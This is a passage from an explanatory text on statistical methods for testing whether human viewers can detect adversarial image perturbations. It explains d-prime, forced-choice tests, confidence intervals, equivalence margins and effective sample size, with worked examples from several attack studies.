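Careless viewers also make an attack look stealthy, because people who answer at random score at chance, just as they would if they couldn't see the changes. Fazlija and colleagues mixed six attention checks into their study. Three were heavily distorted images that anyone should call modified, and three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. They excluded anyone who failed two or more. In their first experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited remained after all the checks and dropouts. Researchers should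 set such rules in advance, so they can't discard viewers for spotting the attack too well.

### Separating sensitivity from willingness to say "changed"

In a single-image test, calling a perturbed image "changed" is a hit, and calling a clean image "changed" is a false alarm. The hit rate alone can't measure detection, since a viewer who calls every image "changed" gets 100%.

A measure called d-prime combines the two rates. It assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of having been changed, and that the strength of this impression varies from image to image along a bell curve. A visible perturbation moves the curve upwards. The viewer says "changed" whenever the impression is stronger than a personal cut-off, which is low for a suspicious person and high for a cautious one. D-prime is the distance between the curves for clean and perturbed images, in standard deviations:

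$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z* is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Moving the cut-off changes both rates but leaves d-prime the same.

The table shows three results with the same hit rate.

| Hits | False alarms | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 40% | 0.05 |
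| 42% | 10% | 1.08 |
| 42% | 2% | 1.85 |

In the top row, viewers can barely tell perturbed images from clean ones. The bottom row has the rates from the M-Attack-V2 study at 16/255. The model predicts that with a neutral cut-off, those viewers would have labelled about 82% of the images correctly, compared with the 70% that the study found. At 8/255, d-prime was about 0.88.

D-prime can also be worked out from the share of correct answers in a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test:

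$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{share correct})$$

In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, viewers were right 60.8% of the time at a budget of 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255, which gives d-primes of about 0.39 and 1.68. A simpler correction for guessing puts visibility at 8/255 at about 22% in both this study and the M-Attack-V2 study, but d-prime at that budget is 0.39 in the first and 0.88 in the second. The simpler correction assumes that people either see a change or guess blindly, while d-prime allows for vague impressions. A paper should report its raw rates so that readers can apply either model.

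D-prime is best calculated for each viewer and then averaged, because pooling people with different cut-offs usually makes them seem less sensitive. If a viewer has no false alarms, the *z* of their false-alarm rate is infinite. A common fix is to add half a false alarm and one clean image to the counts, so 0 out of 25 becomes 0.5 out of 26, or 1.9%.

### Why a score at chance doesn't prove invisibility

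Suppose viewers pick the perturbed image from a pair in 15 of 30 independent trials. Guessing would give the same score on average, but the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from 33% to 67%. If people guess whenever they don't see the change, 67% accuracy means they see it about a third of the time, so the result is compatible with a perturbation that people often notice.

| Correct answers | 95% confidence interval | Largest share of trials in which people might see the change |
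|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 33%–67% | 34% |
| 50 of 100 | 40%–60% | 19% |
| 200 of 400 | 45%–55% | 10% |
| 800 of 1,600 | 48%–52% | 5% |

A small test is also likely to miss a real effect. If people see the change in 20% of trials and guess in the rest, they will be right 60% of the time. In 30 trials, they would need 20 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level, and they would fall short about 71% of the time. Treating "no significant difference" as proof of stealth therefore makes the claim easier to support with a smaller study.

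*Illusory Attacks* (2022) shows how such a result can arise. Ten people watched videos and marked the ones that looked suspicious. They marked about a third of the videos with no attack and 32.4% of those with the new attack, a difference that was not statistically significant. They marked more than 80% of the videos made with two older attacks, so the new attack was clearly harder to notice than those. But ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference between the new attack and no attack.

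Fazlija and colleagues use the 0.2-point margin in an equivalence test. They based the margin on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between their experiments. An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof, so an attack passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. In a small study, an attack will usually fail because the results are too uncertain to rule out such a difference.

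The number of answers can also overstate how much evidence there is. Twenty answers from one sharp-eyed person are not as informative as one answer from each of 20 people. If each person gives *m* answers, and the correlation between answers from the same person is ρ, the number of independent answers is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 20 people give 20 answers each and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the 400 answers are as informative as about 138 independent ones. At 50% correct, the confidence interval widens from 45%–55% to 42%–58%. Answers about similar images can also be correlated. The face study used three photographs of each of ten people, and a perturbation that shows up on one person's smooth skin will probably show up in all three. Fazlija and colleagues use a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much viewers and images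 vary and widens the uncertainty to match.

These formulas give a rough sample size for testing the claim at the start of this section that people are right at most 55% of the time. If the change is invisible, a study needs about 860 independent answers to have a 90% chance of ruling out accuracy above 55% at the 5% level. If each person gives 20 answers, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person, it needs about 2,500 answers from 125 people.
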